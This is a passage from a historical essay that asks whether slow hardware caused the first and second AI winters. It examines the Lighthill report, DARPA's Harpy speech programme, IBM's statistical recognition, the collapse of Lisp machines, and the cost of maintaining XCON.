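Slow progress in AI is therefore compatible with Moore's law. For programs that relied on search, exponential improvement in hardware could produce only linear gains unless someone also found a better method. After six years, a funder would have found such programs searching about one step further ahead, even on the newest machines. These gains were real and regular but small, so the explanation does not require a threshold in computing power.

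Lighthill's argument about combinatorial explosion applies to less of AI than he implied. Moravec estimated that the work in computer vision grows in proportion to the number of points in the picture, so a computer twice as fast can process a picture with twice as many points in the same time. The argument also doesn't explain the timing of the cuts, since combinatorial explosion was just as severe in the 1960s.

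### The replies

The researchers Lighthill criticised did not dispute the mathematics. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, replied that people in AI had understood it for years, and that the subject would be dull if computers could become intelligent through huge random searches. He proposed that Lighthill's category B should stand for "Basic" research, which looks for the general principles of intelligent behaviour and which he thought had produced nearly all the new concepts in AI. Lighthill doubted that heuristics could cope with a lot of knowledge, but Sutherland considered this doubt almost an act of faith, since nobody could yet know.

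John McCarthy replied similarly in a televised debate at the Royal Institution in 1973 and then in print. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* (McCarthy, 1974), he wrote that AI had recognised the combinatorial explosion "from the beginning", and that a heuristic usually meant a device for reducing it. He also corrected Lighthill's claim that a chess program's skill lay in its formula for judging positions. Experiments had shown that choosing which lines of play to examine mattered more.

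McCarthy's point is historically fair, but recognising the obstacle did not mean that researchers had overcome it. He conceded that some people had briefly been too optimistic about general heuristics for theorem proving, and that inventors of general schemes for intelligence had published predictions that failed. He also complained that much AI work got a computer to do something new without explaining how the program worked. He himself judged that AI had been "only moderately successful".

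Lighthill and McCarthy agreed that programs needed a great deal of knowledge. Lighthill concluded from this that the search for general intelligence had failed. McCarthy thought that the main scientific problem was finding ways to represent knowledge in a computer, and that Lighthill's three categories left it out. Neither thought that faster computers were the main thing missing.

Even the requests for a new computer had little to do with speed. Michie wrote that the overriding reason to import PDP-10s was access to the software accumulating in American laboratories, which British machines could not run. Sutherland wanted one for the same reason, since visiting Americans would not come without their programs and students returning from America could not continue their work. He thought that immediately spending a large sum, such as £1 million, would be unprofitable because Britain had too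 few first-class researchers. Michie and Sutherland were openly asking for an expensive machine and could easily have mentioned its speed, which makes it less likely that they were keeping quiet about slow computers, as Moravec suspected his colleagues of doing.

Michie also objected to how Lighthill had worked. He said Lighthill had read the work of leading American researchers without asking for their opinions, and had visited Edinburgh without asking to see its experimental robotics. Michie pointed out that a panel of the SRC's own Computing Science Committee had recommended special encouragement for machine intelligence. The council followed the assessment of Lighthill, an outsider to the field, over that of these computer specialists.

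### What Britain cut

The size of the cut cannot be worked out from the report. Lighthill made no costed recommendations and left detailed decisions to the SRC's boards, and the published version omitted all his comments on particular British projects. An overview published with the online edition of the work by Lighthill and colleagues describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI that lasted almost a decade among British academics and the funding body. The next major programme followed a review meeting in September 1982.

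Edinburgh suffered most visibly, though its AI research continued. Alan Bundy, who joined as a young researcher in 1971, remembers professors quarrelling at "riotous" general meetings before the reorganisation. In his recollections for Archives of IT, he describes the Department of Artificial Intelligence that followed as small and much calmer. It gave him its first new lectureship. Lighthill claimed in his 1982 letter that the changes had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish. He was defending his own report, but the new lectureships show that the university had not abandoned the subject.

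Accounts differ more about the effects abroad. Bundy (2019), in *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence*, blames Lighthill's report for a drastic worldwide fall in AI funding. Haigh considers it unclear how, or even whether, an attack on one controversial British laboratory had such an effect, because Congress was restricting American military research in the same year. Bundy's memory is good evidence about Edinburgh but weaker evidence about why funders in Washington acted as they did.

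### Did the field shrink?

In Communications of the ACM, Haigh supports his doubts about a winter in the 1970s with two sets of figures. The first is the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and around 3,500 by the middle of 1978. Its membership grew about 23 percent a year during what people usually regard as the worst part of the winter, compared with about 19 percent a year in the four years before. The whole ACM grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, and by 1978 one in eleven of its members belonged to SIGART.

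Haigh also cites the frequency of the phrase "artificial intelligence" in a large collection of English-language books, which rose steadily from 1970 to 1980. Conference registration is also consistent with this growth, as nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI meeting in 1977.

These figures make a general loss of interest very unlikely, at least in the United States. They are much weaker evidence about research funding. Joining an interest group costs little, and SIGART's own bulletin later counted researchers in other fields as part of the AI community if they merely thought AI might be relevant to them. If total funding had stayed constant from 1973 to 1978 while the number of researchers grew as fast as SIGART, the money per researcher would have fallen by almost two-thirds. Membership could therefore have risen while individual laboratories were severely short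 of funds. An American society's membership is also weak evidence about Britain, where the SRC made its cuts.

The book counts are an even poorer guide to funding. They include books attacking AI, several of which appeared in these years. Mentions also stopped growing in the mid-1960s, when ARPA was paying generously and early AI was at its best funded. The counts do reflect the broader decline of the 1990s, which suggests that they can show a collapse of public interest, but they show none in the 1970s.

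Haigh presents the counts as a first step and accepts that the few elite laboratories may have suffered. Their researchers and graduates gave the keynote lectures and wrote the memoirs, which may explain why later histories describe the decade as a winter for everyone. There is good evidence that funding fell in the 1970s, mainly at Edinburgh and a few American laboratories, but not that interest fell, since many more people were taking up AI.

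## DARPA's speech recognition programme of the 1970s

In the United States, Congress changed the rules for military research before anyone had judged AI, and for reasons unrelated to the speed of computers. The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 required ARPA to fund research directed at a military mission instead of basic, undirected research. In 1973 Congress went further and banned military funding of research with no direct military use. According to Haigh in Communications of the ACM, legislators were reacting to a Vietnam-era worry that the military was gaining too much power over university research. Responsibility for basic research moved increasingly to the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, and DARPA's money came with more conditions.

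ARPA's Speech Understanding Research programme started in 1971, under the first of these rules, and ended in 1976, three years after the second. It is a useful test of the compute-starvation account because the researchers wrote down in advance what they would deliver and how fast a computer they expected to need.

### The targets of 1971

The programme's planners had good reason to be careful. In 1966 a committee known as ALPAC, sponsored by the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA, reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. The government had spent about $20 million on machine translation research, and after the report it largely stopped funding it. ARPA was funding other AI research generously at the time, even though that research ran on the same generation of computers.

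Three years later, ALPAC's chairman, John Pierce of Bell Labs, wrote to an acoustics journal about speech recognition. According to KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, an unsigned online history, he compared the field's appeal to sponsors with that of schemes for "turning water into gasoline". He thought recognisers would stay very limited unless they understood language almost as well as a native speaker.

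ARPA then asked a study group under Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon University what was feasible. The initial specification called for a vocabulary of 10,000 words, spoken over a telephone, by 1973. The group replied that three years was too short and proposed easier targets for 1976, which Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues reproduce in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*. The program had to accept connected speech, in which words run together, from many cooperative speakers in a quiet room with a good microphone. It needed a vocabulary of 1,000 words, but the grammar could be highly artificial and the task narrow. It had to understand more than 90 percent of sentences. The group thought the program had only a moderate chance of meeting these targets.

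The speed target was a few seconds of computing for each second of speech, on a machine that ran 100 million instructions per second. Such a machine would have been ten times as fast as the CDC 6600, a supercomputer of 1965, and nearly 300 times as fast as the PDP-10 on which Carnegie Mellon eventually ran its best program. With speed doubling every two years, a laboratory would have had to wait about sixteen years to replace its PDP-10 with a machine that fast at the same price. The researchers knew from the start that their own computers were too slow for a practical product, so they promised a program that would be fast enough on a better machine.

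### How Harpy searched

Carnegie Mellon's best program was Harpy, which Bruce Lowerre developed with Raj Reddy, the leader of the university's speech group. In one of the university's grammars for the task, an average of ten words could follow each word, which allowed ten million possible seven-word sentences. A program also had to find where one word ended and the next began. Harpy made this search manageable by doing much of the work before anyone spoke.

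A separate program converted the grammar into a network of words, in which every route from start to finish was a permitted sentence. It then replaced each word with a smaller network of possible pronunciations and adjusted the joins between words, because people pronounce the end of a word differently depending on what follows. The finished network covered 1,011 words and had 15,000 nodes, each standing for a short speech sound. Building it took 13 hours on a KL-10, the faster model of PDP-10.

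When someone spoke, Harpy split the recording into short segments and matched them against the network from left to right. At each segment i, it gave every node n that it could reach a score:

S(n, i) = match(n, i) + the highest S(m, i − 1) among the active nodes m that lead to n.

Here match(n, i) measures how well the segment fits the sound at that node. If two routes arrived at the same node, Harpy kept only the better one, since both could continue in the same ways. It then dropped every node whose score fell too far below the best, a method called beam search. Harpy therefore kept more routes, and ran more slowly, when many had similar scores than when one was clearly ahead.

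Merging routes prevents a combinatorial explosion because the work grows only with the number of nodes times the number of segments. Dropping weak routes reduces the work further. Harpy typically matched only about 3 percent of the network, or some 450 nodes. This cut the computation about 33-fold compared with matching every node, which equals the gain from ten years of hardware progress at a doubling every two years. However, the program may discard the right sentence if its opening sounds match badly.

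### What the programme achieved

In September 1976, Carnegie Mellon demonstrated Harpy, which answered spoken requests to search a collection of documents. Reddy reported in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* that it got 3 percent of words wrong and misunderstood 5 percent of sentences, half the permitted rate. In *Speech understanding systems* (1977), the programme's steering committee reported that it got 91 percent of whole sentences right for five speakers. The two sentence figures are compatible because a sentence with one wrong word can still produce the right search.

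Harpy used about 28 million instructions for each second of speech, roughly a tenth of what the targets allowed. On the assumed 100 MIPS machine, it would have processed speech faster than it was spoken. But it ran on an older PDP-10 at about 0.35 MIPS and, according to KubeDojo, took 80 times as long as the speech itself. Sentences in this task lasted about 2.6 seconds, so each took three and a half minutes to process. Carnegie Mellon estimated the cost at about five dollars a sentence.

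The other systems did worse. The table gives the official results that Erman and colleagues report. HWIM came from the research company Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), and the last system listed came from the System Development Corporation (SDC).

| System | Vocabulary | Words that could come next, on average | Sentences misunderstood | Million instructions per second of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
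| Harpy | 1,011 | 33 | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II | 1,011 | 33 and 46 | 9% and 26% | 85 |
| HWIM | 1,097 | 196 | 56% | 500 |
| SDC | 1,000 | 105 | 76% | 92 |

HWIM did about eighteen times as much computing as Harpy for each second of speech and misunderstood eleven times as many sentences. The comparison is unfair to HWIM, whose grammar allowed six times as many words at each point, but it shows how much Harpy's success depended on its restricted language. A 1,000-word vocabulary is much easier to recognise when the grammar rules out nearly all the words at every step.

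Carnegie Mellon tested Harpy and Hearsay-II, another of its systems, on the same task with the same sentences, so the two can be compared directly. (Reddy gives a higher error rate for Hearsay-II on the simpler grammar, 16 percent.) Hearsay-II used separate modules for sounds, words and grammar, which exchanged hypotheses through a shared store. Its developers thought Harpy did better partly because its efficiency let it keep considering doubtful routes for longer, and partly because it had better rules for the joins between words. They added that Harpy's test runs needed less computing, which had let its builders debug and tune it far more. This supports Moravec's argument that computing power matters because it determines how many experiments people can run. Here, though, a better program made the extra experiments possible on the same kind of computer.

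Reddy called the programme one of the few cases in AI where a five-year prediction came true "on time and within budget". He had led the winning team, but the written targets support his claim.

### Why DARPA stopped

DARPA nevertheless did not fund a successor. According to an often repeated story, the agency had expected a system that could take spoken commands from a pilot, felt duped when it received one that understood only words in a particular order, and cancelled a $3-million-a-year contract in 1974.

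DARPA cannot have cancelled the whole programme in 1974. BBN's *Speech Understanding Systems* (1976) is a progress report to ARPA for the three months to the end of January 1976, so the agency was still paying for the work then. Hearsay-II's developers stopped active work at the end of 1976, when the programme ended. The complaint about word order also fits Harpy, which nobody outside Carnegie Mellon could have judged as a finished system in 1974. DARPA may have cut a particular contract that year, or begun to lose interest, but the programme ran for its planned five years and the agency then declined to renew it.

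The story may still be right that officials were disappointed. If so, they were judging the work by hopes that went beyond its targets. Cockpits are noisy, and pilots under pressure do not keep to an artificial grammar, but the study group's written targets from 1971 had excluded both difficulties.

No public document settles why DARPA ended the programme. David Carlstrom, a DARPA officer, gave an overview of it at a symposium in December 1977, but the summary of his talk in *Voice Technology for Interactive Real-Time Command/Control Systems Application* (Breaux, Curran and Huff, 1977) gives no reason. In the same volume, Mike Curran of the Naval Air Development Center notes the programme's termination but describes a booming field. More than a dozen government agencies were supporting work on voice systems, and government and industry funding was rising overall while shifting from basic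 research towards engineering. Companies were packaging recognisers for specific markets.

Curran was an organiser with a stake in the subject, and he gave no totals. KubeDojo describes the years from 1975 to 1986 as a funding winter for American government research on speech and translation. Both descriptions could be accurate if basic research lost money while product development gained it, as one would expect under a law requiring military usefulness. A programme whose software took minutes to process one sentence in a restricted language was vulnerable under such a law, even though it had met its targets.

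Slow hardware contributed to that vulnerability, but a faster machine would have removed only part of it. By the end of 1977 a Carnegie Mellon researcher had Harpy running faster than real time on several tasks, using an experimental computer with multiple processors, but the program still needed a fixed grammar. Reddy reported word error rates on spoken digits of 2 percent after tuning to the speaker, 7 percent without tuning and up to 11 percent over the telephone. Running Harpy faster would not have removed those errors, which came from differences in voices and lines.

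### IBM's overnight sentences

IBM worked on speech throughout these years without DARPA's money. According to Haigh's *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM, it hoped that speech recognition would create demand for its mainframes at a time when smaller computers were taking its customers. A program's need for an enormous amount of computing, a drawback for DARPA, was therefore closer to an attraction for IBM.

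Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM treated recognition as a problem in probability. Given a recorded sound A, the program looks for the sequence of words W that makes

P(W) × P(A | W)

as large as possible. P(W) is the probability that someone would say those words, and P(A | W) is the probability that the words, once spoken, would produce that sound. The group used hidden Markov models, which represent speech as a chain of unobserved steps with a probability for each transition. Linguists might help to choose the structure of a model, but the computer estimated the probabilities from examples.

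Carnegie Mellon had tried a statistical approach inside ARPA's programme. James Baker's Dragon, the subject of his thesis *Stochastic Modeling as a Means of Automatic Speech Recognition*, ran in April 1974 and searched every route through a network with transition probabilities. It got 51 percent of sentences wrong, compared with 69 percent for Hearsay-I, the university's first system, but it was five to ten times slower. Lowerre's thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system*, describes how Harpy kept Dragon's network, left out the probabilities and searched only the best few routes. The statistical approach was available and promising in 1974, but very slow on the computers of the time.

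By 1984 IBM could reliably transcribe words from a vocabulary of 5,000, but a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence. By the end of the 1990s ordinary personal computers could take continuous dictation using products such as Dragon NaturallySpeaking, which veterans of the IBM and Carnegie Mellon teams had developed.

A rough calculation can show how much of this improvement hardware alone could have delivered. If "overnight" means ten hours and the sentence took five seconds to say, the mainframe was 7,200 times too slow for dictation. If it also cost a thousand times as much as a personal computer, computing power per dollar had to grow 7.2 million-fold, or about 23 doublings, before a personal computer could run the same program in real time. The table compares this with fourteen years of progress at three rates.

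| Growth in computing power per dollar | Gain from 1984 to 1998 | Further speed-up needed |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every two years | 128-fold | 56,000-fold |
| Doubling every eighteen months | 645-fold | 11,000-fold |
| Doubling every year | 16,000-fold | 440-fold |

Nordhaus estimates a more than two-thousandfold improvement from the 1980s to the 1990s, which falls between the second and third rows. Hardware therefore supplied between 7 and 14 of the 23 doublings, and perhaps slightly more. The assumptions are rough, and different ones could easily move the total by two or three doublings. IBM's researchers may also have had little reason to make an experimental program efficient. But hardware alone probably did not close the gap, and a more efficient way of searching must have contributed a factor of at least several hundred.

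The same calculation gives a different result for Harpy, which was 80 times too slow in 1976. If speed doubled every two years, a machine of the same price could have run it in real time by about 1989. If cheap personal computers ran at 1 MIPS in 1990 and doubled in speed every year, as Carnegie Mellon's figures suggest, they would have reached the necessary 28 MIPS by about 1995. Their owners could then have asked for documents, but only in sentences that the 1976 grammar permitted.

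### What the new method added

Faster computers would have made Harpy convenient, but dictation required a program that could handle sentences not covered by a hand-written grammar. Erman and colleagues doubted that more complex kinds of knowledge could easily be added to Harpy's simple network, and warned that the network and the time needed to build it grew very large as the language became richer. Estimating probabilities from examples avoided much of this manual work. In a later talk that KubeDojo cites, Jelinek said that accuracy rose from 35 to 75 percent when IBM replaced statistics supplied by experts with automatically estimated ones. The talk does not describe the test in detail, so the figures only illustrate the size of the change.

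Such estimates require a lot of text. A vocabulary of 5,000 words has 25 million possible pairs of neighbouring words, and a program needs many examples to learn which pairs people use. Before the web, machine-readable English was scarce. IBM's largest supply was about 100 million words of legal documents that it had transcribed while defending itself against antitrust actions, an average of four words for every possible pair. A laboratory with a much faster computer in 1974 would still have had little text for it to learn from, although cheaper computers and storage later made large collections easier to assemble and use.

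Sphinx, a program of 1987, combined IBM's kind of statistical model with the network search that Lowerre had developed for Harpy in the 1970s. Reddy's *Speech Research at Carnegie Mellon* describes Sphinx as the first program to recognise continuous speech accurately from a large vocabulary for any speaker.

Machine translation followed a similar course after a longer delay. In the late 1980s, more than twenty years after the ALPAC report, IBM applied its statistical techniques to translation, with results that Haigh calls as spectacular as those in speech. By then, computing power per dollar had grown about 2,000-fold, assuming it doubled every two years, and the method had changed as well. ALPAC's criticism of the translation programs of 1966 was fair, but their failure was a poor guide to how well computers would eventually translate.

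### The cut and the wait

Of the cases from the first AI winter, speech recognition best supports the explanation that a lack of computing power was to blame. A promising statistical method existed by 1974, but it ran too slowly to be useful and became a consumer product only after computers had improved by a factor of thousands. The group with the largest computers also kept its funding and made the most progress, as this explanation predicts. But computing power was only one of several shortages. If DARPA had given Carnegie Mellon a 100 MIPS machine in 1976, Harpy would have responded immediately and Baker could have tested many more versions of Dragon, but neither system would have had IBM's 100 million words.

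The shortage is a much weaker explanation for DARPA's decision. The study group had allowed for slow computers in its targets, and Harpy met them, but the agency still ended the programme. DARPA's return to speech recognition does not track improvements in hardware either. *Speech Recognition* (Baumann, 1986) collects the papers from a workshop DARPA held in February 1986, when, by Moravec's account, the typical AI laboratory still used machines of about 1 MIPS. KubeDojo credits the revival to a programme manager, Charles Wayne, who required research groups to test their programs on shared data with a neutral evaluator. DARPA's support for speech research grew in the late 1980s and 1990s, while much of the rest of AI was losing its funding.

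## The collapse of Lisp machines and expert systems after 1987

The commercial AI boom of the 1980s rested on two products. Lisp machines were workstations built to run Lisp, and expert systems were the best-known programs that ran on them. Both markets collapsed after 1987. Lisp machine makers failed largely because ordinary computers improved so fast, so better hardware helped cause this part of the second AI winter. Expert systems could run on these cheaper computers and failed for a different reason.

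### What a Lisp machine did

Richard Greenblatt and Thomas Knight began building a Lisp machine at MIT in 1973. AI programs were outgrowing the memory that a PDP-10 could address. The new machine could address more memory and served one person at a time.

In Lisp, a variable can hold a whole number and later a decimal or a list, so the computer must check the types of two values when it adds them. An ordinary processor needs extra instructions for these checks, which could make a simple addition take five times as long. A Lisp machine stored a few extra bits with each item in memory to record its type. It added the two values as if they were whole numbers while checking their types. If the check failed, it discarded the result and redid the addition correctly.

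The machines also helped to manage memory. Lisp programs constantly create and abandon lists, and the system must find the abandoned ones and reuse their space, which is called garbage collection. The hardware in Lisp machines let them do this a little at a time while the program kept running. They also stored lists compactly. Each element of a list normally takes two places in memory, one for the item and one for the address of the next element. If the next element is in the adjacent place, a couple of extra bits can record this instead of the address, which roughly halves the space.

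Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI) came out of the MIT project, and Xerox and Texas Instruments also sold Lisp machines. Symbolics sold about 100 of its first model, at $70,000 each, and LMI sold about 200 of its main model. By 1988 all manufacturers together had produced perhaps 7,000 machines.

### How ordinary chips overtook them

A specialised processor can start well ahead of mass-market chips and still lose to them. Suppose a Lisp machine runs programs five times as fast as an ordinary computer of the same price and date. This assumption favours the Lisp machine, since the fivefold gain applies to simple additions, not everything a program does.

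Designing a processor costs about the same whether the manufacturer sells a hundred or a million. If the design costs $20 million (an invented figure), a company that sells a million chips has to recover $20 from each. Spread over all 7,000 Lisp machines, the same cost is about $2,900 per machine, and over LMI's 200 it is $100,000. Several companies divided those 7,000 sales, and each had to pay for its own designs.

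A company with so few customers cannot afford new designs as often, so its machines improve more slowly. If ordinary chips double in speed every T years and Lisp machines every S years, a lead by a factor of a lasts for

log2(a) / (1/T − 1/S) years.

The table applies this to a fivefold lead:

| Lisp machines double in speed | Lead lasts, if ordinary chips double every two years | Lead lasts, if ordinary chips double every eighteen months |
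|---|---|---|
| Every three years | 13.9 years | 7.0 years |
| Every four years | 9.3 years | 5.6 years |
| Never | 4.6 years | 3.5 years |

Moravec gave a doubling time of eighteen months for computing speed in the 1980s. At that rate, ordinary chips would have erased a fivefold Lisp machine lead in 1980 by 1987, even if Lisp machines doubled in speed every three years. Delays reduced the lead further. Symbolics shipped its second model, the 3600, a year late, long enough for ordinary chips to become about 1.6 times as fast. Computing in general began to improve faster around 1985, which left Lisp machine companies even less time.

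In the late 1980s, a laboratory could buy seven Sun-3 workstations for what Symbolics had charged for one of its first machines, and each Sun-3 ran Lisp roughly as fast as the KL-10.

The manufacturers saw the problem and tried to put their designs on single chips. From 1987 Symbolics sold machines based on such a chip, including boards that fitted inside Sun and Macintosh computers, and Texas Instruments made a similar board for the Macintosh. LMI went bankrupt before it could sell its next machine. Desktop computers soon ran Lisp faster than Lisp machines did, and most manufacturers had left the business by the early 1990s.

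According to LIMSWiki's *Expert system*, Intellicorp and Inference Corporation, two leading sellers of tools for building expert systems, turned to versions for personal computers. Some customers stopped using Lisp in their finished products. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) describes a program at AT&T that works out which parts a telephone exchange needs. Its developers wrote the prototype in Lisp but based the final version on C, which ran on any Unix computer.

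The end of the Lisp machine cost investors money and closed some of the best-known AI companies, but it took little computing power away from AI researchers. It should have helped expert system vendors, because their customers no longer needed a $70,000 workstation.

### How XCON worked

The most famous commercial expert system was XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to check orders for its VAX computers. Customers could choose from hundreds of components, and an order might leave out a necessary cable or combine incompatible parts. DEC had tried three times to automate the checking with conventional programs. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon (not the Yale researcher who warned of an AI winter) began a fourth attempt in December 1978 and originally called the program R1.

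R1 kept a description of the order and the partly finished configuration in its working memory. Its knowledge consisted of rules, each with a list of conditions and an action. One rule had eight conditions, including that the program was placing circuit boards in a box, that the next board was of a type that connects terminals, and that the box had enough free slots. If all eight were true, the rule's action was to check for panel space. R1 repeatedly looked for rules whose conditions were true, applied one and looked again. If two rules fitted and one was a more specific version of the other, it chose the more specific one.

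R1 had 772 rules in June 1980 (McDermott, 1980). Of these, 480 were about configuring computers, and the rest contained the general knowledge needed to use them. On average, three rules could follow any other, and a configuration took about 800 steps, so trying every sequence would have meant examining 3^800 possibilities, a 382-digit number. But the rules were specific enough that they almost always determined the correct next step, and R1 had to try alternatives in only one part of the task. R1 avoided Lighthill's combinatorial explosion because its builders had supplied knowledge that made most searching unnecessary.

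DEC tested the program on 50 orders in late 1979. Each order took an average of two and a half minutes on a KL-10, or about two hours in total. McDermott's *The Formative Years* reports that a team of six experts spent eight hours checking the results for the first order, two hours on the second and about an hour on each of the others, about 58 hours in all. They found twelve mistakes, all easy to correct. Even in 1979, people's time limited the project much more than computer time did.

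### The cost of keeping it right

The first version of McDermott's program had about 250 rules and could configure simple orders. He guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed. The program tripled within months, because special cases needed twice as many rules as the basic task. When an expert pointed out a mistake, the discussion usually produced several new rules as well as a correction.

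The system kept growing after DEC took over. Polit, a DEC employee, reports 2,500 rules in *R1 And Beyond* and says that maintenance is probably the largest cost of an expert system. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, report about 3,500 rules after more than 50 person-years of work. Soloway (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, gives 6,200. The last two figures were published only a year apart, so the 3,500 was probably an older count.

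| Date | Rules in XCON |
|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 |
| June 1980 | 772 |
| About 1984 | 2,500 |
| 1986 | 3,500 |
| 1987 | 6,200 |

About half of the additions to XCON that Bobrow and colleagues analysed refined what the program already did. The other half covered new computer models or new tasks, such as laying out cables. Existing rules also changed because DEC kept changing its products. Soloway reports that about half of the 6,200 rules changed every year, or about twelve each working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change.

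Maintaining expert systems required specially trained staff. The DEC engineers who first took over XCON did not know its programming language and needed about a year and a great deal of help from Carnegie Mellon. DEC later trained people with a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. By 1989 it had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, according to Haigh in Communications of the ACM.

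Whether this was worthwhile depends on the savings, and estimates of those differ widely. DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a set of lecture notes, gives $25 million a year for XCON. Other histories give $40 million over six years, or less than $7 million a year. If each of the 59 staff cost $100,000 a year, the figure Moravec later used for a researcher, DEC was spending nearly $6 million a year on them. The higher estimates make XCON an excellent investment, while the lowest leaves hardly any profit after maintenance. This comparison is rough because the 59 people also looked after other systems. Because sources disagree about the period the $40 million covers, the figure is not safe to quote without stating one.

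Bobrow and colleagues judged the maintenance expensive but well worth the cost, and DEC probably was better off with XCON than without it. But DEC was an unusual customer. It built computers, had worked with AI laboratories for years and processed enough orders to spread the cost, with XCON having handled 80,000 by 1986. Haigh argues that the market for expert system software failed because most other companies could not develop the skills to use it. They had bought programs to replace scarce experts, then needed to hire new experts to maintain the programs while a shortage of AI specialists was pushing up wages.

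Few expert systems got as far as XCON. *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, 1987) describes the telescope's system as one of very few rule-based systems ever to enter operation. This is the developers' impression, not a survey result, but they wrote it in May 1987, when companies had been investing in the technology for several years.

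Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. These databases also began as a disputed idea in research laboratories and reached the market through start-ups at about the same time, but companies such as Oracle thrived. Both kinds of software benefited from cheaper computers, so hardware does not explain why one succeeded and the other failed. A database company could sell much the same program to every customer, whereas an expert system needed a new set of rules for each task.

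### Brittleness

Expert systems are called brittle because they can perform well on the cases their rules cover and then fail badly on cases just outside them. This is partly because most expert systems contained conclusions without the reasoning behind them. Mycin, a medical program from Stanford, had rules linking symptoms to diseases but no model of how a disease causes symptoms. Bobrow and colleagues note that such rules often do not specify the limits of the knowledge they contain. If an unusual patient meets a rule's conditions, the program applies the rule anyway.

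Changes in the world can make a correct rule wrong. The University of Auckland reproduces an XCON rule about fitting devices into a cabinet. The rule applies unless the computer is one of five named VAX models. If DEC introduced another model that needed the same exception, the rule would wrongly apply to it until someone added its name.

Rules can also interfere with one another. *A Modifiable Approach to Expert Systems Development*, a University of Maryland technical report, lists common problems of large systems, including rules that take effect when they shouldn't and rules that run in an unpredictable order. The number of possible conflicts grows much faster than the number of rules, since 772 rules form about 300,000 pairs and 6,200 form about 19 million. Most pairs in XCON never interacted because McDermott had grouped the rules by subtask, but this protection depended on good organisation.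 Bottaci (1985) concluded in a thesis that knowledge written as rules is easy to extend only if it is suitably organised, and that knowledge represented in other ways is just as easy to extend if it is too.

A faster processor solves none of these problems. On a machine 90 times as fast as the KL-10, R1 would have configured an average order in under two seconds instead of two and a half minutes, but it would have produced the same configuration with the same mistakes.

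Speed did matter in other ways. DEC found the Lisp version of XCON's rule language too slow for daily use and rewrote it in Bliss. An early version of the Dipmeter Advisor, an expert system for oil exploration, was so slow that it held up the specialists it was supposed to help. Bobrow and colleagues also describe programs that reason from first principles about how a device works. These were less brittle in principle, because they could handle faults that nobody had listed, but their long chains of reasoning usually made them too slow for practical problems. Faster computers might have made them usable, but someone would still have had to write down a fairly complete set of principles for each subject.

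DEC and AT&T got more help from better ways of organising knowledge. DEC created a rule language, RIME, to make XCON's successor easier to maintain. AT&T's system stored its product knowledge in a form the computer could check for contradictions, often before anyone used it. Wright and colleagues found that product experts could understand the descriptions with a little help, even though some of AT&T's products changed almost as fast as DEC's.

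The most ambitious response to the shortage of knowledge was Cyc, which Doug Lenat started in the 1980s at an American industrial research consortium. He wanted to give a program enough everyday knowledge to learn the rest by reading, and he estimated that writing it down would take about 2,000 person-years. Cyc now contains some 30 million rules, but Haigh reports that a single consistent body of knowledge proved impossible to build. The program was not able to take over the work of adding knowledge from people as planned.

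### Could programs have learned the rules?

Those who blame a lack of computing power can accept all this and still argue that people had to write rules by hand because computers were slow. If a program had learned its rules from past orders, DEC would not have needed so many people to write them. The print-reading programs that Moravec described support this argument, since they began to learn from examples only above 100 MIPS, a speed that AI laboratories did not reach until the mid-1990s.

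Learning rules can take far more calculation than applying them. Suppose a program has to discover one rule with eight conditions, chosen from 100 possible conditions, by testing every combination on 1,000 past orders. There are about 186 billion combinations, so it must perform 186 trillion tests. At a million tests a second, which is optimistic for a 1 MIPS machine, this takes almost six years. A machine 90 times as fast would still need 24 days to find that one rule.

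A better method is to start with the single most useful condition, then repeatedly add the one that improves the rule most until the rule has eight. This takes 772,000 tests, which the slower machine can run in less than a second. The method can miss conditions that are useful only in combination, so more computing power would still help by allowing a wider search. But the obstacle in the 1980s was partly a lack of good learning methods, and faster machines would have removed that obstacle only by helping researchers find those methods sooner.

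The reply holds only if customers also had enough past cases with reliable answers. DEC had its past orders, but many companies wanted an expert system because a few people carried the knowledge in their heads. Even DEC had no single source for its component data when work on R1 began. Much of the data was not machine-readable, and collecting it took about three months of one person's time.

The program would then have had to handle new products. When DEC launched a computer, there were no past orders for it, but salespeople needed correct configurations immediately. A system that learned only from past orders would have been least reliable on the products that made XCON expensive to maintain. To avoid this, it would have had to learn from a few examples or from the engineers' documents. Checking what it had learned would also have had to cost less than employing the 59 people who maintained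 DEC's rules by hand.

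## Strategic Computing and the Fifth Generation: programmes that bought faster hardware

Two government programmes in the 1980s funded much faster computers for AI programs. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982, and DARPA followed with the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983. According to Haigh in Communications of the ACM, DARPA's programme was based on the assumption that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision were ready for large-scale use once hardware improved. The two programmes are the nearest thing to an experiment on the compute-starvation account, because they should have produced much better AI if slow computers were the main thing holding it back.

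Rivalry with Japan helped secure American funding. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, a pioneer of expert systems, warned that without massive public investment Japan would overtake the United States in computing, as it had in televisions and motorcycles.

### The computing DARPA thought it needed

DARPA's plan for the programme, *Strategic Computing* (1983), estimated that the first five years would cost about $600 million, with annual spending rising from $50 million in 1984 to $150 million in 1986. War on the Rocks, a defence policy website, puts total spending from 1983 to 1993 at over $1 billion.

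The plan had three military applications: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. The planners estimated how much computing power each would need, partly by scaling up from laboratory experiments.

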